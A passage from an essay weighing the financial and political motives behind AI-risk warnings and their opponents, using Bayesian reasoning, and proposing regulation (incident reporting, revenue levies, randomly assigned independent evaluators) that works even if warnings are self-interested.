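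The partial evidence from Washington doesn't suggest that present harms are being ignored. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of which aim to mitigate harms. UA.News reports that Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety and on who pays for data centers' electricity, although the company may have wanted weaker rules on either subject. Public First also helped elect Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law against AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

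Critics who point to neglected harms also compete for attention. *Brainrot* (2026) describes companies, campaign groups and academics trying to influence which AI risks policymakers put first, and argues that loss of skills and addiction have received too little attention. The argument may be right, but lawmakers can only judge it by comparing the harms.

### Jobs, grants and government power

Hot Air's main accusation, made in early December 2026, is that Amodei's rules would depend for enforcement on institutions controlled by Anthropic, its founders and investors, and the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and they have funded much of the research on AI safety. Hot Air describes the outside auditors as legally separate from Anthropic "but not functionally so".

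It supports this with gossip about housemates and sexual partners, but some of the ties are real. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which was for years the largest funder of AI safety work. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. A bank regulator would want to know about such ties before choosing an auditor.

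METR's unflattering report on Anthropic's pace suggests that the company does not control its evaluators. According to Hot Air's own summary of Amodei's plan, evaluators could also come directly from the government. Nolan reports that the Center for AI Safety organised a coalition statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the flotation. They included Jacob Coxon, the former employee who had warned about extinction.

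Safety groups that quarrel with Anthropic can still gain grants and jobs when people are worried about AI. If a law required embedded evaluators and only a few groups had the skills, those groups would have a guaranteed market. That is a good reason to ask about their funding as well as the companies'.

Others could also benefit from the warnings. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and the media among the groups whose income AI threatens. A lawyers' association might sincerely worry about bad legal advice and also be glad to see a cheap competitor banned. Officials would gain authority if they were given the power to block models.

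Governments also accuse one another. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and a state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Yet China's own AI safety framework warns that AI is accelerating towards recursive self-improvement, according to Hot Air. The Chinese government has no reason to create work for American safety groups, so those groups probably did not simply invent the concern. But Chinese officials may have picked up the idea from American research, in which case the framework is weaker evidence than an independent finding would be.

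### The interests of those who reject the warnings

People who call the warnings exaggerated also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which would save money with fewer rules. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 449 stakes that Sacks held in companies with ties to AI. He denied a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules. Nvidia sells more chips if companies train more models. A company that tells customers its AI is safe is also advertising, usually more directly than one that says its AI is dangerous.

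Opponents of regulation also have a structural advantage because, as NDTV Profit points out, it is much easier to stop a law than to pass one. If a bill had an even chance of passing the House, of passing the Senate and of avoiding a veto, it would have a one in eight chance of becoming law. Its opponents would need to win at only one of those stages. So although Leading the Future spent less than Public First, it may have got more for its money.

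Opponents can also redirect attention by arguing that America must beat China, which can make almost any safety rule seem dispensable. AI Now says the prospect of human-level AI does the same to labour rights. Some opponents would gain power from a federal law that overrode state rules without replacing them, because companies would be free to make more decisions themselves.

Everyone in this debate has interests, but critics on the left have smaller ones. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, though its royalties are hardly comparable to a $12.5 million donation. AI Now depends on donors, and academics who have spent years saying that AI is overrated would find it embarrassing to change their minds.

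### What a motive proves

A bad motive doesn't make a claim false. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, joined health groups in supporting a law to let the government regulate tobacco. Its rivals opposed the law partly because limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from Marlboro, Philip Morris's leading brand. Philip Morris may well have been thinking about its market share, but that doesn't weaken the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

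The motive behind a warning affects how much it should change your mind. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A careful expert with nothing to gain might warn you 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. That expert's warning should raise your estimate to 50%. A company that profits from alarm might warn you 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 70% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 24%.

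The company's warning is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, but it is not a reason to think the model is safer than before. Reassurance from someone who profits from it is also weak evidence. Test results depend less on motives if an outsider can repeat the test, so UK AISI's finding about Claude Mythos Preview is more useful than anything Amodei or Andreessen could say about the model.

Some people have given warnings at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. He now forecasts AI for a living as head of the AI Futures Project, but he took the financial risk first. His decision is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that his forecasts are accurate. Sincere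 people make mistakes too, as Hinton did when he told hospitals to stop training radiologists, which he had no obvious financial reason to say.

A company can show that it is sincere only by doing something a cynical company wouldn't. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in 2026 after refusing to drop limits on military uses of Claude, which is a better example than a six-week delay followed by a rise in its shares. But that refusal concerned military use, so it doesn't directly support the company's warnings about losing control of AI.

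### Rules that work even if the warnings are cynical

A government can judge a rule without knowing Amodei's motives, which may be mixed, by checking whether each part would still be worthwhile if the company that proposed it were lying. A duty to report incidents passes this test fairly well, because a company that exaggerated the danger would still have to file accurate reports, and the government could punish it for false ones. A rule that let established companies decide which models counted as dangerous would fail the test, because they could use it against a newcomer.

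A levy proportional to AI revenue would burden smaller competitors less than a flat charge would. At 0.2%, a company with $500 million in AI revenue would pay $1 million, and Anthropic would pay about $75 million. The levy could fund the audits, so smaller companies wouldn't have to buy a full set of their own.

Anthropic's framework would require officials to treat equally capable models alike. That rule would help here, especially if officials had to publish a reason for any exception. A company that proposes tests should also have its own models tested first. If Anthropic's motive were to hold back its rivals, such a law would appeal to it much less.

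An antitrust exemption could cover only safety information and the timing of dangerous research, so companies still could not discuss prices or customers. It could require them to meet with a government lawyer present, publish what they agreed and reapply every year.

A frontier AI law could state that it leaves laws on discrimination, fraud and privacy unchanged. Congress could also give the new testers their own budget so that they don't take staff from the agencies that enforce those laws. These steps would limit the damage if AI Now is right about distraction from present harms, and would have very little downside otherwise.

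**Evaluators.** A public body could assign evaluators by lot, as the Gujarat trial did with pollution auditors. Suppose a company needs two evaluators and has ties to 4 of the 12 approved organisations. If the company chose, it could pick two with ties every time. A random draw would select two with ties about 9% of the time. The public body could reduce that to zero by excluding anyone with a close family or financial tie.

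Strict conflict-of-interest rules might exclude most qualified evaluators. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and finding independent funding, but training new evaluators will take years. In the meantime, a government could require every evaluator to disclose its donors and personal ties, and bar only those with a direct stake in the company under review.
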